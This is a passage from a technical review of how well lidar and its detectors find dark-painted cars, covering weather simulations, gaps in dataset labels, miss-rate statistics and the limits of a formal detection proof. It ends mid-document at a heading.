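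### Whether bad weather has to switch the system off

Alavi and colleagues argue that manufacturers may not need to switch automated driving off completely in bad weather, and that a lidar could support it in towns and traffic jams if the road is dry. German law limits drivers to 50 km/h when visibility is below 50 m, while the team calculated a permissible speed of 66 km/h.

With half a second of delay, the permitted speed on a dry road falls to 50 km/h, which leaves no margin. On a wet road it falls to 39 km/h, so the vehicle would have to drive more slowly than the law allows. Fog often leaves the road damp, and rain and snow nearly always wet it, so the dry-road condition excludes much of the weather in question. The study gives no deceleration for a snow-covered road. If such a road allowed 2 m/s², a 45 m detection range would permit only 48 km/h, even with no delay.

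The argument also depends on the vehicle having an accurate estimate of its current detection range for black paint. This range varies because fog is patchy. A lidar that still detects white cars and road signs at 80 m may fail to detect black cars at 25 m, so an estimate based on the objects it detects would be too high. The estimate would have to come from a measurement of the fog, for example from the light it scatters back, and assume the darkest likely car. The vehicle would also require an estimate of the road's grip.

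Water can affect a lidar in ways that the simulation leaves out. The companion paper compares its rain model with published tests from a weather chamber, in which one lidar kept only about 40% of its points in rain above 100 mm/h. The simulation did not reproduce this, and the team suspects the cause was water running down the lidar's window. Spray from other vehicles is another problem. *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2024) describes measurements in which a jet of water mist reduced the points on the front of a car from 757 to between 292 and 325. The mist came from a nozzle, not from a lorry on a wet motorway, but a similar loss would be serious for a black car, which returns fewer points to begin with.

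The calculation supports slowing down as an alternative to switching off if the vehicle can reliably measure fog and grip, but it does not show that current vehicles can. Manufacturers may also have reasons unrelated to lidar for switching off, such as cameras that can no longer detect lane markings.

### How far to trust the simulated car

Alavi and colleagues checked their fog and rain models against chamber tests on bright targets. In the main comparison, the real target was a 1 m² white panel with 80% reflectance, 23 m from the lidar, and the simulated and measured point counts agreed well in fog. For dark targets, they cite one experiment in which a different lidar lost low-reflectance objects at a visibility similar to that at which their black car was lost. This is encouraging, but they give no error margins because the measurements needed to calculate them are not public. They found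 no experiments to test the snow, dust and pollution models against.

The amount of light that fog scatters back is also uncertain. The companion paper's value is about a hundred times that given by the only earlier formula the team found. The choice of value changes how many false points surround the black car, but not how much light reaches it.

Recordings from real snow suggest that the snow model is incomplete. *Beyond the Snowflakes* reports that detectors found more cars as snowfall became heavier in both datasets it examines. Removing the points caused by airborne snow improved average precision (a combined score for missed and false detections) by 6.72% on average in one dataset, so airborne snow did impair detection, but the upward trend remained after this filtering. The proposed explanation, still untested, is that snow lying on a car enlarges it and replaces a glossy surface with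 a matt one. This could matter a great deal for a black car, because snow reflects strongly at 905 nm, but the simulation includes snow only in the air.

The uniform reflectance of 4% is another simplification. A real black car has number plates and reflectors that send light straight back to its source, so a lidar can register them well beyond 60 m. But these parts are small, and at 100 m the beams of an HDL-64E are about 30 cm apart horizontally and 70 cm vertically, so they would often miss a European number plate, which is 52 cm by 11 cm. The rear window returns little light to the lidar because it lets much of the light through and reflects most of the rest away. Compared with the simulated car, a real one would probably return fewer points at short range and a few stray ones at long range.

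The results do not apply to smaller vehicles either. In roadside measurements, *MR-LiDAR* (2026) reports about as many points from a bicycle at 20 m as from a car at 40 m.

The study's lidar is an old model, and newer ones have a longer range. *AevaScenes* (2026), a dataset recorded with lidars that measure speed as well as distance, tests detectors at ranges of up to 400 m, but this does not establish how far such a lidar can detect black paint. If it could detect a white car at 400 m, the square-root law would give about 89 m for a black one. A vehicle with a half-second delay could then travel at 99 km/h on a wet road and still stop in time, so the study's tightest motorway limits may not apply to a current sensor.

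A longer-range lidar helps little if the detector does not use distant points. The study's speed limits for white cars assume detection at up to 240 m, which its own detector did not achieve. A detector whose grid ended at 70.4 m, like that of PointPillars, would limit the vehicle to 87 km/h on a wet road with half a second of delay, whatever the colour of the car ahead. A manufacturer would have to repeat the analysis with its own lidar and a detector trained on that lidar's data.

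### Other studies that weaken or remove returns

Pham and colleagues imitated dark paint by deleting points from real recordings. They randomly removed 60% of the points on every labelled object in KITTI, a loss that they took from earlier measurements as roughly equivalent to a change from white to black. They then ran five detectors on the altered scans:

| Detector | Fall in number of objects detected |
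|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 23.5% |
| PointPillars | 20.8% |
| Apollo (Baidu's driving software, version 5.5) | 20.1% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 15.0% |
| TED | 9.8% |

Here the detectors are at fault, because 40% of the points remained. The boxes around the objects they still found also shifted. For PointPillars, the number that shifted by more than 10 cm in some direction equaled about a third of its detections.

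Removing a fixed 60% of points is a crude model of black paint. By the range law, a black car close to the lidar loses few points and one beyond the maximum range loses all of them, so 60% fits only a narrow band of distances near that limit. Some cars in KITTI were already black, so they lost points twice, first to their paint and then to the simulation. The test is still useful because it covers cars with sparse points, which the simulation by Alavi and colleagues mostly omits.

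Pham and colleagues found that retraining detectors on a mix of one-third original and two-thirds altered scans helped somewhat, reducing the changes in detection by 0.8% to 10.6%.

In *Robust 3D Object Detection using Probabilistic Point Clouds from Single-Photon LiDARs*, Goyal, Gutierrez-Barragan and colleagues (2025) simulated an earlier step, the raw photon counts from which a lidar calculates distance. They weakened the signal relative to the background light, as happens with distant or dark objects. As the signal fell from ideal to the weakest level, a detector's average precision for cars on KITTI fell from 82.5% to 50.7%. The decline was gradual, unlike the sudden disappearance in the simulation by Alavi and colleagues. But they weakened the signal across the whole scene, so the result does not measure how well the detector finds one black car among brighter ones.

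Goyal and colleagues also tried keeping the doubtful points and giving the detector a confidence value for each. At the weakest signal, this raised average precision for pedestrians from 37.0% to 49.5%, but for cars only from 50.7% to 51.3%.

A weak signal can also put points in the wrong place, and deleting points does not simulate this. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) tested both deleting and moving points, using algorithms that search for the most harmful changes. Deleting points reduced the CenterPoint detector's average precision for nuScenes cars by 15.1%, while moving them reduced it by 65.5%. Errors caused by dark paint are not selected to be the most harmful, so real losses should be smaller. But a simulated black car that only loses points may still be easier to detect than a real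 one.

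## What recorded driving data can show about rare misses

A simulation can estimate the distance at which a lidar loses a black car, but not how often this leads to a miss on real roads. In principle, engineers can measure that from recorded drives by counting the dark cars a vehicle met and working out what share its detector missed. But public recordings often leave out cars that returned no light, and they rarely contain enough separate encounters to support a claim about a rare failure.

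### How common dark cars are

According to the paint manufacturer Axalta (2025), black cars made up 23% of worldwide production in 2025, behind white at 29% and ahead of grey at 22%. Black's share was 22% in Europe and 26% in Asia. If 23% of the cars on a road are black, a random group of ten will include at least one black car 93% of the time.

These figures cover new cars, so the share on the road also depends on what people bought in earlier years. They describe visible colour, so the share of cars that are dark to a lidar could be higher or lower than 23%.

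Most encounters with black cars are not demanding for the lidar. As calculated earlier, a vehicle whose lidar detects black paint only up to 45 m can still travel at 60 km/h on a wet road with a one-second delay and stop within that range. In town, a black car will therefore normally come within range in time.

In a dangerous encounter, a black car has stopped in the automated vehicle's lane and the vehicle is approaching fast or in fog. This is much rarer than meeting a black car, but engineers can't estimate how rare by multiplying the frequencies of the separate conditions. Traffic may be more likely to stop suddenly in fog, for example, so the true frequency could be higher than the product.

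### How datasets leave out cars without points

The nuScenes dataset shows how a car that returned no light can be left out of a test. According to *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025), the self-driving company Motional (formerly nuTonomy) recorded 1,000 short scenes in Boston and Singapore with two cars, each carrying a lidar, six cameras and five radars. Annotators labelled two frames per second, mainly from the lidar and camera data, and interpolated some boxes between frames. The team then discarded boxes that contained no lidar or radar points, because the objects in them were probably hidden or far away. But a black car in plain view 70 m ahead could also have an empty box, which would be discarded too.

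Fong and colleagues acknowledge that labelling based on lidar and radar biases evaluation against camera-only detectors, which are penalised for missing objects that are not visible in any camera image. The same procedure favours lidar detectors, because they are not penalised for missing a car that appears only in the camera images.

In *Far3Det*, Gupta, Kanjani and colleagues (2022) found that 147,702 of the 944,881 labelled objects within 80 m in the nuScenes training set, or 15.6%, had no lidar points in the scan concerned. This does not quite fit the account by Fong and colleagues, since the team should have discarded most of these labels. It may have kept some because they had radar points. Gupta and colleagues write that nuScenes detector evaluation ignores such objects by default.

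Many of the objects without lidar points were hidden behind something else. To find those that weren't, Gupta and colleagues projected the boxes and lidar points onto the camera images. They treated an object as hidden if its box largely overlapped with another box at least 5 m in front of it, or if there were lidar points at least 10 m in front of it. About a third of the objects without points were not hidden by this test, which the team gives as 5.44% of the whole dataset.

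Gupta and colleagues attribute the missing points to hidden objects and long distances, and did not examine paint. But distance alone does not seem to explain why objects in plain view are missing points. Such objects make up 5.44% of all labelled objects within 80 m, or about 61,600. The team lists 13,085 of them between 50 and 80 m away in the training and validation data. If both counts use the same definitions, nearly four-fifths are closer than 50 m.

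Some of the closer objects may be traffic cones or other small things that fell between the lidar's beams. Others may have been hidden after all, because the check does not recognise that a pedestrian standing directly behind a parked car is hidden. Dark paint could explain some of the rest. A researcher could test this with fairly little effort by finding the cars among these objects in the camera images and noting their colour.

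Gupta and colleagues report that almost 50% of objects beyond 50 m have no lidar points. However, they give 100,123 as both the number of all labelled objects at this distance and the number with lidar points, so their counts support either 45% or 31%.

Combining ten lidar scans reduced the share of training objects with no lidar points from 15.6% to 10.0%. The nuScenes lidar makes 20 scans per second, so ten scans take half a second, and a vehicle at 95 km/h travels 13 m in that time.

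The missing objects also affect detectors' scores. Gupta and colleagues tested several detectors on cars 50 to 80 m away, first excluding and then including those that were in plain view but had no lidar points. Including them lowered average precision from 28.5% to 20.5% for CenterPoint, a lidar detector, and from 45.9% to 35.2% for FCOS3D, which uses only camera images. The camera detector's score probably fell because distant objects are also small and faint in the images.

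An unlabelled car is harder to account for than a labelled car without lidar points. Gupta and colleagues checked 20 frames from each of the 150 nuScenes validation scenes for missing labels beyond 50 m. They rejected a scene if any of these frames was missing more than two labels, and only 38 scenes remained.

Some benchmarks also remove objects that returned a few points. *MR-LiDAR*, the roadside benchmark mentioned earlier, excludes frames in which the target has fewer than 40 lidar points, because annotators could not reliably determine an object's size and position from a single scan below that number. The rule is sensible for getting accurate bounding boxes, but it excludes many of the sparse objects that detectors tend to miss.

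The training software can apply a similar filter. MMDetection3D's default setting for CenterPoint required at least five lidar points in a box. Gupta and colleagues lowered the minimum to one so that the detector could learn from sparse objects.

Annotators could label many dark cars by working backwards from a closer scan. A parked black car that returns no lidar points at 70 m may return hundreds at 20 m. Because the car has not moved, annotators can draw a box around it in the close scan and copy the box into the earlier scans. They should check the camera images to confirm that nothing blocked the view, and the test has to keep the boxes that contain no lidar points. A moving car is harder to label this way unless it records its own position.

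Another option is to start from the camera images, as Zendel and colleagues did in their search of the Audi recordings. Motional's nuImages is a suitable collection, with 93,000 labelled images from nearly 500 drives. Fong and colleagues originally planned to include lidar data, but left it out after the calibration and synchronisation procedures changed. With that data, researchers could have looked for cars that appear in the images but not in the point cloud.

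### Splitting a miss rate by condition

Even with complete labels, a detector can have a low average miss rate and still miss many dark cars. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, propose splitting the rate by condition. They divide encounters into conditions that do not overlap and together cover every case, and then add up the contributions:

P(miss) = Σ P(miss | condition j) × P(condition j)

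Suppose 1% of encounters involve a dark car under difficult conditions, and the detector misses 30% of these cars. In the other 99% of encounters, it misses 0.1% of cars. The total miss rate is 0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.4%, and three-quarters of the misses come from the difficult 1% of encounters.

The split shows that improving detection in the difficult encounters would help most. A detector that never missed a car in the easy encounters would still have a total miss rate of 0.3%. Reducing the miss rate in the difficult encounters from 30% to 3% would lower the total to about 0.13%.

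The frequency of a condition and the miss rate within it can come from different sources. Salay and colleagues suggest estimating how common rain is from weather records and how common each car colour is from vehicle sales statistics, and note that these frequencies vary by region. A manufacturer could measure the miss rate for dark cars in a dedicated test and combine it with their local frequency. If the share of difficult encounters in the example rose from 1% to 2% in winter, the total miss rate would rise to about 0.7% with no change in the detector.

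The manufacturer still has to choose the conditions well. "Black car" is too broad, because it combines cars 10 m away, which the lidar detects easily, with cars 60 m away, which it may miss. A narrower condition, such as a black car more than 40 m ahead on a wet road, gives a more useful miss rate but needs its own data. Salay and colleagues suggest deriving the conditions from a HAZOP, the method that Zendel and colleagues used to list lidar hazards.

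Salay and colleagues also extend the calculation from misses to crashes. They multiply how often a dangerous situation occurs by the probability of a harmful series of misses in it, and by the probability that such a series ends in a crash. They work through one situation, a vehicle approaching a stopped car at up to 40 km/h, using the PointPillars detector and test frames from KITTI.

Salay and colleagues split the frames into crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 m, and all others. Crowded scenes made up only 3.5% of the frames but contributed 89% of the upper bound on harmful misses, because there was so little data on them. PointPillars missed the car ahead in 4.5% of 67 crowded frames, compared with 5.2% of 1,479 uncrowded ones. But with only 67 frames, the true miss rate in crowded scenes could have been much higher than measured, so they used upper limits of 11.0% for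 crowded scenes and 6.7% for uncrowded ones.

A manufacturer with few recordings of dark cars would get a high upper bound on its miss rate for those cars, even if its detector worked well. The remedy would be to record more dark cars.

The final bound in the case study was about one harmful series per 10,000 approaches, or one every 5,000 km, assuming an intersection every 500 m and a stopped car at each. This is an upper bound based on cautious assumptions, not a prediction of how often the vehicle would crash. But no manufacturer could call a vehicle safe based on such a figure, and the team's data, which included more than 1,500 frames, could not support a lower one.

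### How many trials a claim needs

The least data that can support a claim follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a detector misses a share α of the cars in some condition. If the trials are independent, the probability that it detects n cars in a row is (1 − α)^n. A detector with this miss rate could therefore pass a test without a single miss by luck. To keep the probability of this at or below a chosen value δ, the test needs

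(1 − α)^n ≤ δ

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − α) ≤ ln δ. Since ln(1 − α) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% means setting α to 0.01 and δ to 0.05. The formula then gives 298.1, so the test needs 299 independent trials without a miss. A limit of 0.1% needs 2,995. At 95% confidence, n is about 3/α, so a limit ten times stricter needs about ten times as many trials. Raising the confidence from 95% to 97.5% has a much smaller effect, increasing the number for a 1% limit from 299 to 368.

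The zero-failure bound gives the minimum number of trials. A 1% limit on the miss rate requires 299 trials if the detector misses no cars during the test and 473 if it misses one.

Ordinary driving is a slow way to collect trials in a rare condition. If 1% of encounters are difficult, a manufacturer has to record about 29,900 encounters to obtain 299 difficult ones. A test of 2,995 random encounters with no misses would support an overall miss rate below 0.1%. But only about 30 of those encounters would be difficult, which is enough to show only that the detector misses fewer than 10% of dark cars under those conditions.

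The manufacturer can instead seek out the rare condition. Patel and Jung note that recording it more often than it occurs on the road changes the overall average but provides the trials needed to test that condition. The formula from Salay and colleagues can then weight each condition properly.

A team could park many different black cars on a closed road and drive towards them. The cars need to vary because 299 approaches to the same one would reveal little about other paints and body shapes. The tests should also take place on different days, since dust and damp can change how much light a car returns.

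### Why frames do not count as separate trials

Frames in public driving datasets are not independent trials. The validation part of nuScenes has 6,019 frames, about twice the 2,995 independent trials needed for a 0.1% limit, but they come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. Consecutive labelled frames are half a second apart and show mostly the same cars from almost the same position.

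A black car that stays in front of the recording vehicle for a whole scene appears in about 40 labelled frames. Its paint is the same in all of them, so a lidar that detects the car in one frame will probably detect it in most of the others. A test with 299 frames could come from eight such scenes and contain only eight dark cars.

Under the standard statistical correction for grouped data, m frames whose results have an average pairwise correlation of r carry as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent frames. If m is 40 and r is 0.5, that is about two independent frames.

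According to Fong and colleagues, the 1,000 nuScenes scenes come from 83 continuous drives. Scenes from the same drive share the vehicle, the day and the weather, so they are not fully independent, and the number of independent trials may be smaller than 1,000.

The case study by Salay and colleagues shows how much the assumption of independence can matter. The detector processes ten frames per second. The tracking software drops a car only after the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames, so a few isolated misses do no harm. Under the worst conditions the team found, interrupting braking for about half a second, or five more frames, can lead to a collision. A harmful series therefore contains at least 14 missed frames, and an approach lasts at most 55 frames.

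For uncrowded scenes, Salay and colleagues assumed that the detector misses each frame independently with a probability of 6.7%. The probability of a harmful series, meaning 14 or more misses in 55 frames, is then about 1 in 87,000. But the same share of missed frames could arise if the detector always missed the same 6.7% of cars and never missed the others. Then 6.7% of approaches would contain a harmful series, nearly 6,000 times as many.

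Salay and colleagues acknowledge that if the reflectance of a car's surface causes an error, the error will recur in every frame. They consider it reasonable to assume that errors in different frames are independent for typical cars, but not for unusual ones, which they say need a separate formula. If the detector missed even 0.1% of cars throughout the approach, the risk would be about ten times the case study's total bound.

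A real black car falls between these extremes because it returns more light as the lidar vehicle gets closer. The misses will be continuous at long range and then mostly stop. At 40 km/h on a clear day, they should stop early enough for the lidar vehicle to brake, but in thick fog they may not.

### Moving a threshold from one condition to another

Few manufacturers could record 299 independent sequences for every combination of paint, distance and weather. Testing would need far fewer recordings if results from near distances also held at far distances, or results from clear weather also held in rain. Patel and Jung examined whether results carry over in this way in October 2026, using their groups of four PointPillars networks and the strict filter described earlier.

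The filter rejects a box if its uncertainty is above a threshold. Patel and Jung used two measures of uncertainty. One rises when the networks' boxes overlap less, and the other rises when the networks are less confident that a car is there. For each condition, they started with a strict threshold and relaxed it step by step until the data no longer showed, with 95% confidence, that wrong boxes made up at most a chosen share of the accepted boxes in an average frame.

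Patel and Jung then applied the threshold unchanged in another condition and tested whether the limit was still met, was exceeded, or could not be judged because the data were insufficient. They set the boundary between near and far at the median distance of the detected boxes, which was 34.8 m in KITTI and 21.4 m in nuScenes. For weather, they compared clear and rainy daytime scenes in nuScenes. They also moved thresholds between the two datasets as a control.

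Counting each frame as a trial gave a definite result in 168 of 240 tests. At a limit of 1%, changing the distance from near to far produced more wrong boxes than allowed on KITTI in one of five random splits of the data, and changing it from far to near did so on nuScenes in three of five. No change of weather had this effect, but for one of the uncertainty measures the team could not find a threshold in rain that met the limit in the first place.

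At a looser limit of 10%, thresholds set at near distance failed at far distance, and thresholds set in clear weather failed in rain. Each failure occurred for at least one uncertainty measure in at least four of the five divisions. The limit held every time for transfers from far to near and from rain to clear weather. The table shows three of the transfers that failed at this limit. The separation score measures how well the uncertainty distinguishes correct boxes from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

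| Change of condition | Share of wrong boxes before filtering | Separation score |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 34% to 76% | 0.915 to 0.845 |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 19% to 51% | 0.729 to 0.655 |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 33% to 42% | 0.844 to 0.856 |

In rain, the separation score rose slightly even though the filter let through too many wrong boxes. Engineers who relied on this score alone would not have noticed the problem. The rainy scenes also differed from the clear ones in location and traffic, so rain may not have been the cause.

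When Patel and Jung counted each recorded sequence, rather than each frame, as one trial, which they argue is necessary, only 5 of the 240 tests gave a definite result. All five showed that the 10% limit was met on nuScenes. The 150 validation scenes were too few for a 1% limit, which requires 299 scenes to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it. KITTI had 45 drives, and only 24 of the nuScenes scenes were rainy. The failures in the frame-based tests are therefore a reason to collect more data, but they do not prove that the thresholds fail in new conditions.

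A more basic problem for dark cars is that the study's 1% limit applies only to wrong boxes among those the filter accepts, not to cars the system misses. Patel and Jung count a frame with no accepted boxes as having no errors, so a filter that rejected every box would meet the limit while giving the planner no cars.

The thresholds in the study came fairly close to this. Those that met the 1% limit in a new condition let through at most 29% of the correct boxes, so no more than about a quarter of the labelled cars in KITTI would reach the planner. Patel and Jung therefore say that a safety case using such a filter also needs a target for the minimum share of labelled cars that reach the planner.

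The filter probably rejects dark cars more often than light ones. When a car returns only a few points, the four networks' estimates of its position are likely to differ and their confidence that it is there is likely to be low, and the filter measures both. Patel and Jung did not sort their results by colour, so this remains to be tested. Their second target would also count only labelled cars, so the labels would have to include cars that returned no points.

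A test of this target could treat each approach to a different dark car as one trial. The detector would pass if it found the car while the vehicle still had enough room to stop. With 299 independent approaches and no failures, a manufacturer could claim a failure rate below 1% for the conditions it tested. Before recording anything, the manufacturer should check that the lidar has enough range to pass. At 95 km/h on a wet road, a lidar that detects black paint only up to 60 m would fail however good the detector was.

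## What can be proved about a hand-designed detector

Recorded trials can put an upper bound on a detector's average miss rate, but even 299 successes in a row do not guarantee that it will detect the next car. A mathematical proof can cover every obstacle that meets its assumptions, including kinds that nobody has recorded. Bansal and colleagues proved such a result for Depth Clustering, the hand-designed algorithm described earlier. Their "detectability model" uses an obstacle's height and distance, the lidar's beam angles and the algorithm's settings to determine whether the algorithm will detect the obstacle. But the proof assumes that every pulse that hits a solid surface within range produces a return, which is not reliably true for black cars.

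### A smaller definition of detection

Benchmarks usually count a car as detected only if the reported box has the right class and closely matches the label. Bansal and colleagues ask for less, because they only want the vehicle to avoid collisions. As mentioned earlier, a vehicle avoids every obstacle if it stays out of their combined area. For a vehicle at position x and obstacles that cover the areas O₁ to O_M, this means

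x ∉ O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ … ∪ O_M

This condition doesn't depend on what the obstacles are or where one ends and the next begins. An obstacle's height matters only if the vehicle might fit underneath, as with an overhead sign.

This leaves the distance to the obstacle and a line on the road that the vehicle may not cross. A circle centered on the lidar passes through the nearest point of the obstacle, and the line is the tangent to the circle at that point. It extends across the width of the obstacle as seen from the lidar. In their tests, Bansal and colleagues required the detections to cover at least 75% of this line.

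If the algorithm places a car too close, the vehicle brakes early, which is a nuisance but does not cause a collision with that car. If it places the car too far away, the vehicle may brake too late. The requirement therefore allows any underestimate but limits overestimates to 10 cm plus 5% of the true distance. At 60 m this allows an overestimate of up to 3.1 m, which the planner has to subtract from the distance available for stopping.

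Under the smaller definition, the vehicle needs to know how fast an obstacle is moving to decide whether the obstacle could get in the way. If it can't measure this reliably, Bansal and colleagues say it has to assume a high speed, so it will sometimes brake for objects that pose no danger.

### How Depth Clustering finds an obstacle

The algorithm first arranges the lidar's measurements in a range image. Each row corresponds to one laser beam, each column to one direction of the rotating sensor, and each cell holds a distance. Bansal and colleagues use the main lidar on Waymo's recording vehicles as their example. It has 64 beams and takes a measurement every 0.136°, so its range image has 64 rows and about 2,650 columns.

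The algorithm then works up each column from the bottom. For each pair of neighbouring beams, it calculates the slope of the line that joins their two returns:

α_r = atan2(|R_{r−1} sin ξ_{r−1} − R_r sin ξ_r|, |R_{r−1} cos ξ_{r−1} − R_r cos ξ_r|)

R is the measured distance and ξ is the beam's angle below the horizontal. The first term is the height difference between the two returns, the second is their horizontal separation, and atan2 converts them into an inclination angle. This angle is 0° on a flat road and 90° on a vertical surface, such as the back of a van.

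The algorithm next removes the ground. It assumes that the lowest return in each column lies on the road, then checks upward for a change in inclination angle greater than a threshold, which Bansal and colleagues set at 10°. It treats the return where this change occurs, and every return above it, as part of an obstacle.

Finally, the algorithm groups the remaining returns into clusters. It joins two neighbouring returns if the angle between the laser beam and the line connecting them exceeds a threshold, again 10°. At 60 m, this joins horizontal neighbours whose distances from the sensor differ by less than about 0.8 m. The search moves only between directly neighbouring cells, so missing returns can split one car into several clusters.

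Bansal and colleagues analyse a simpler version than the original. In *Efficient Online Segmentation for Sparse 3D Laser Scans*, Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss used a threshold of 5° for ground removal and 10° only for clustering. They also smoothed the angles in each column, because the Velodyne HDL-64 produces many stray distance readings, and let the search for ground spread sideways as well as upwards.

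These steps could matter for an obstacle with few returns. Smoothing can flatten a sharp change in angle that comes from a single return, and a sideways search can reach a return through its neighbour when the direct path from below is blocked. The proof covers neither step, and it also leaves out the clustering and the noise filter. It therefore shows that the algorithm will separate an obstacle's returns from the road, but not that it will draw a good box around them.

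### The theorem

The proof needs the height at which each beam hits an obstacle. For a lidar mounted at height H_L, beam r has fallen to this height at a horizontal distance D:

H_r(D) = H_L − D tan ξ_r

Let r be the lowest beam that hits the obstacle, so that beam r − 1 meets the road in front of it. Let h be the height of the obstacle, which for now has a vertical face and stands on flat ground. Theorem 1 states that the algorithm detects the obstacle if and only if one of these conditions holds:

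1. H_r(D) ≤ h < H_{r+1}(D) and α_th < atan2(H_r(D), |D − H_L / tan ξ_{r−1}|)
2. h ≥ H_{r+1}(D)

In the first case, only one beam hits the obstacle. The detector counts that beam's return as an obstacle point if the line from the last road return to this return is steeper than the threshold α_th. The term H_L / tan ξ_{r−1} is the distance at which the beam below meets the road, so the difference inside the bars is the gap between that point and the obstacle.

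In the second case, at least two beams hit the obstacle. Their returns lie one above the other, so the line between them has an angle of 90°, while the road has an angle of 0°. The angle changes first from 0° to α_r and then from α_r to 90°. At least one of these changes must be 45° or more, which is well above the 10° threshold.

If the beam below meets the road 1 m in front of the obstacle, a single return is enough when it is higher than 1 m × tan 10°, or about 18 cm. If the gap is 3 m, the return must be higher than about 53 cm. Road returns are farther apart at longer distances, so a single return is rarely enough there, and the guarantee depends mostly on getting two returns.

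Bansal and colleagues extended the theorem to sloping obstacles, sloping roads and obstacles with a gap underneath, such as a saloon car with 27 cm of ground clearance. With the Waymo lidar's beam angles, the minimum height at which the algorithm is certain to detect an upright, sloping or raised obstacle stayed under 0.5 m out to the sensor's stated range of 75 m, so any ordinary car is tall enough.

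The proof also allows for errors in measured distance. At 60 m, the beams are about 33 cm apart on average, so if two neighbouring returns are each off by 2 cm in opposite directions, the line between them tilts by only about 7°. Zendel and colleagues measured errors of this size on black surfaces in a laboratory test. Errors this small would not invalidate the proof, but missing returns could.

### What the theorem takes for granted

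Bansal and colleagues list three constraints. C1 requires every beam that meets a solid obstacle or the ground within the lidar's maximum range to produce a recorded return from the first surface it hits. C2 requires the obstacle to be wide enough for a beam to land on it, about 18 cm at 75 m. C3 requires at least one return from the ground in front of the obstacle. The main Waymo lidar's beams first reach the road 6.7 m away, so closer obstacles need additional sensors mounted lower on the vehicle.

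A car easily satisfies C2 and usually satisfies C3. The difficulty is C1. Bansal and colleagues allow two exceptions to it, one for dust, smoke, fog or rain in the air and the other for "adversarial objects with extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces".

A later paper on air taxis, *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), states the assumption more bluntly. It requires that if a beam produces no return, there is no solid surface in its path within a known range. It too describes extremely absorbent objects as adversarial and places them outside its scope. If a black car returned nothing, the safety software would treat the space it occupies as empty.

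C1 also applies to the road. The beam from a lidar 2.2 m above a flat road hits the surface 60 m away at an angle of only about 2°. By the range law, a matt road with 20% reflectance would send back less than a fifth as much light as a black panel with 4% reflectance facing the lidar at the same distance. Real asphalt is rough and probably returns more, but a wet road may return less. At long range, therefore, the road may stop producing returns before a black car does.

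The theorem does not define the inclination angle when one of the two returns is missing. For a car with two returns, this gap in the proof is probably easy to close by comparing them with the last return the lidar recorded from the road. This does not work for a car with no returns, because there is nothing to compare.

### Where a black car falls outside the proof

A black car does not break C1 all at once. For the lidar in the earlier examples, which reaches 200 m on a white surface, Guo's noise model gives the share of pulses that register from black paint at each distance. About four beams would hit the body of a car at 45 m in each column, not counting the rear window. If each pulse registers independently of the others, the chance that two neighbouring beams both produce a return is as follows:

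| Distance to black car | Pulses that register | Chance of two neighbouring returns in a column |
|---|---|---|
| 41 m | 84% | 93% |
| 45 m | 50% | 50% |
| 50 m | 16% | 7% |

The guarantee goes from nearly certain to nearly useless as the distance increases by 9 m. The algorithm might still detect something at 50 m, where the car spans about 15 columns and at least one of them would contain a pair in two scans out of three. But a single pair covers about a fifteenth of the car's width, far short of the 75% that Bansal and colleagues require, and a noise filter might remove it.

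The word "adversarial" does not fit this failure. In machine learning it normally describes an object designed to fool a detector, and Bansal and colleagues use it this way elsewhere, when they discuss attacks on neural networks. People don't choose black cars to evade lidar. A manufacturer can reasonably handle deliberate attacks in a separate security analysis, but it can hardly do that with black paint, which Axalta found on 23% of new cars.

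If the exception for "extremely absorbent" surfaces covers only special coatings and not ordinary black paint, C1 would require a black car to return every pulse out to the lidar's maximum range. This reading has some support at short range, since the black surfaces that Zendel and colleagues scanned at 2.5 m gave as many points as their reference surface.

Whether a black car could do so depends on the reflectance for which that maximum range holds. Bansal and colleagues use 75 m for the Waymo lidar but do not give a reflectance. If the 75 m is for a surface with 80% reflectance, the range law gives only 17 m for black paint with 4% reflectance. If it is for a surface with 10% reflectance, the range law gives 47 m for the same paint. So C1 either excludes ordinary black cars or, on these figures, is false for them over part of the 75 m range.

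### The test on Waymo recordings

Bansal and colleagues also ran the complete algorithm, including the steps the proof leaves out, on recordings from the Waymo Open Dataset. They picked 16 clear-weather scenes at random from the 202 scenes in the validation set, and could not use more because they had to examine every possible miss by hand. The scenes include city streets, highways and residential areas, in light and heavy traffic.

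| Stage of the test | Number of labels |
|---|---|
| All labelled vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and unknown objects | 98,224 |
| At least 6.7 m from the lidar, as C3 requires | 93,030 |
| Posing a risk of collision | 7,565 |
| Detected, according to the automatic check | 7,402 |
| Candidate misses | 163 |
| Explained by a label that did not fit the object | 153 |
| Explained by a detection in several pieces | 10 |
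| Remaining misses | 0 |

An obstacle posed a risk of collision if the area it could reach overlapped the area the vehicle could occupy before stopping. Keeping only these obstacles removed 92% of the labels. This restriction is sensible for a safety test because missing an object matters little if it could not collide with the vehicle.

In 153 of the candidate misses, the label was visibly larger than the object or offset from it. The algorithm had found the object, but its box covered too little of the label or lay too far behind the label's front edge. In the other ten, which were consecutive frames of one vehicle, the algorithm had split the vehicle into several boxes. Bansal and colleagues argue that these boxes together would have prevented a collision.

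These explanations are plausible, but the team based them on the point cloud, where dark surfaces may not appear. If a car's bumper and tailgate returned light but its black sides did not, its points would fill only part of a correctly drawn label. An inspector who saw only the points could conclude that the label was too large. Nothing in the paper indicates that this happened, and label errors are common enough to explain all 153 cases. Camera images from the same moments could show whether dark surfaces caused any of them.

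The automatic check was also lenient because it accepted any underestimate of distance, so a detection in front of a car could count as a detection of the car. An algorithm that reported a wall 7 m away in every direction would have passed with no misses. A test must also count false alarms to rule this out, and Bansal and colleagues gave no figure for them.

### What zero misses in 16 scenes can support

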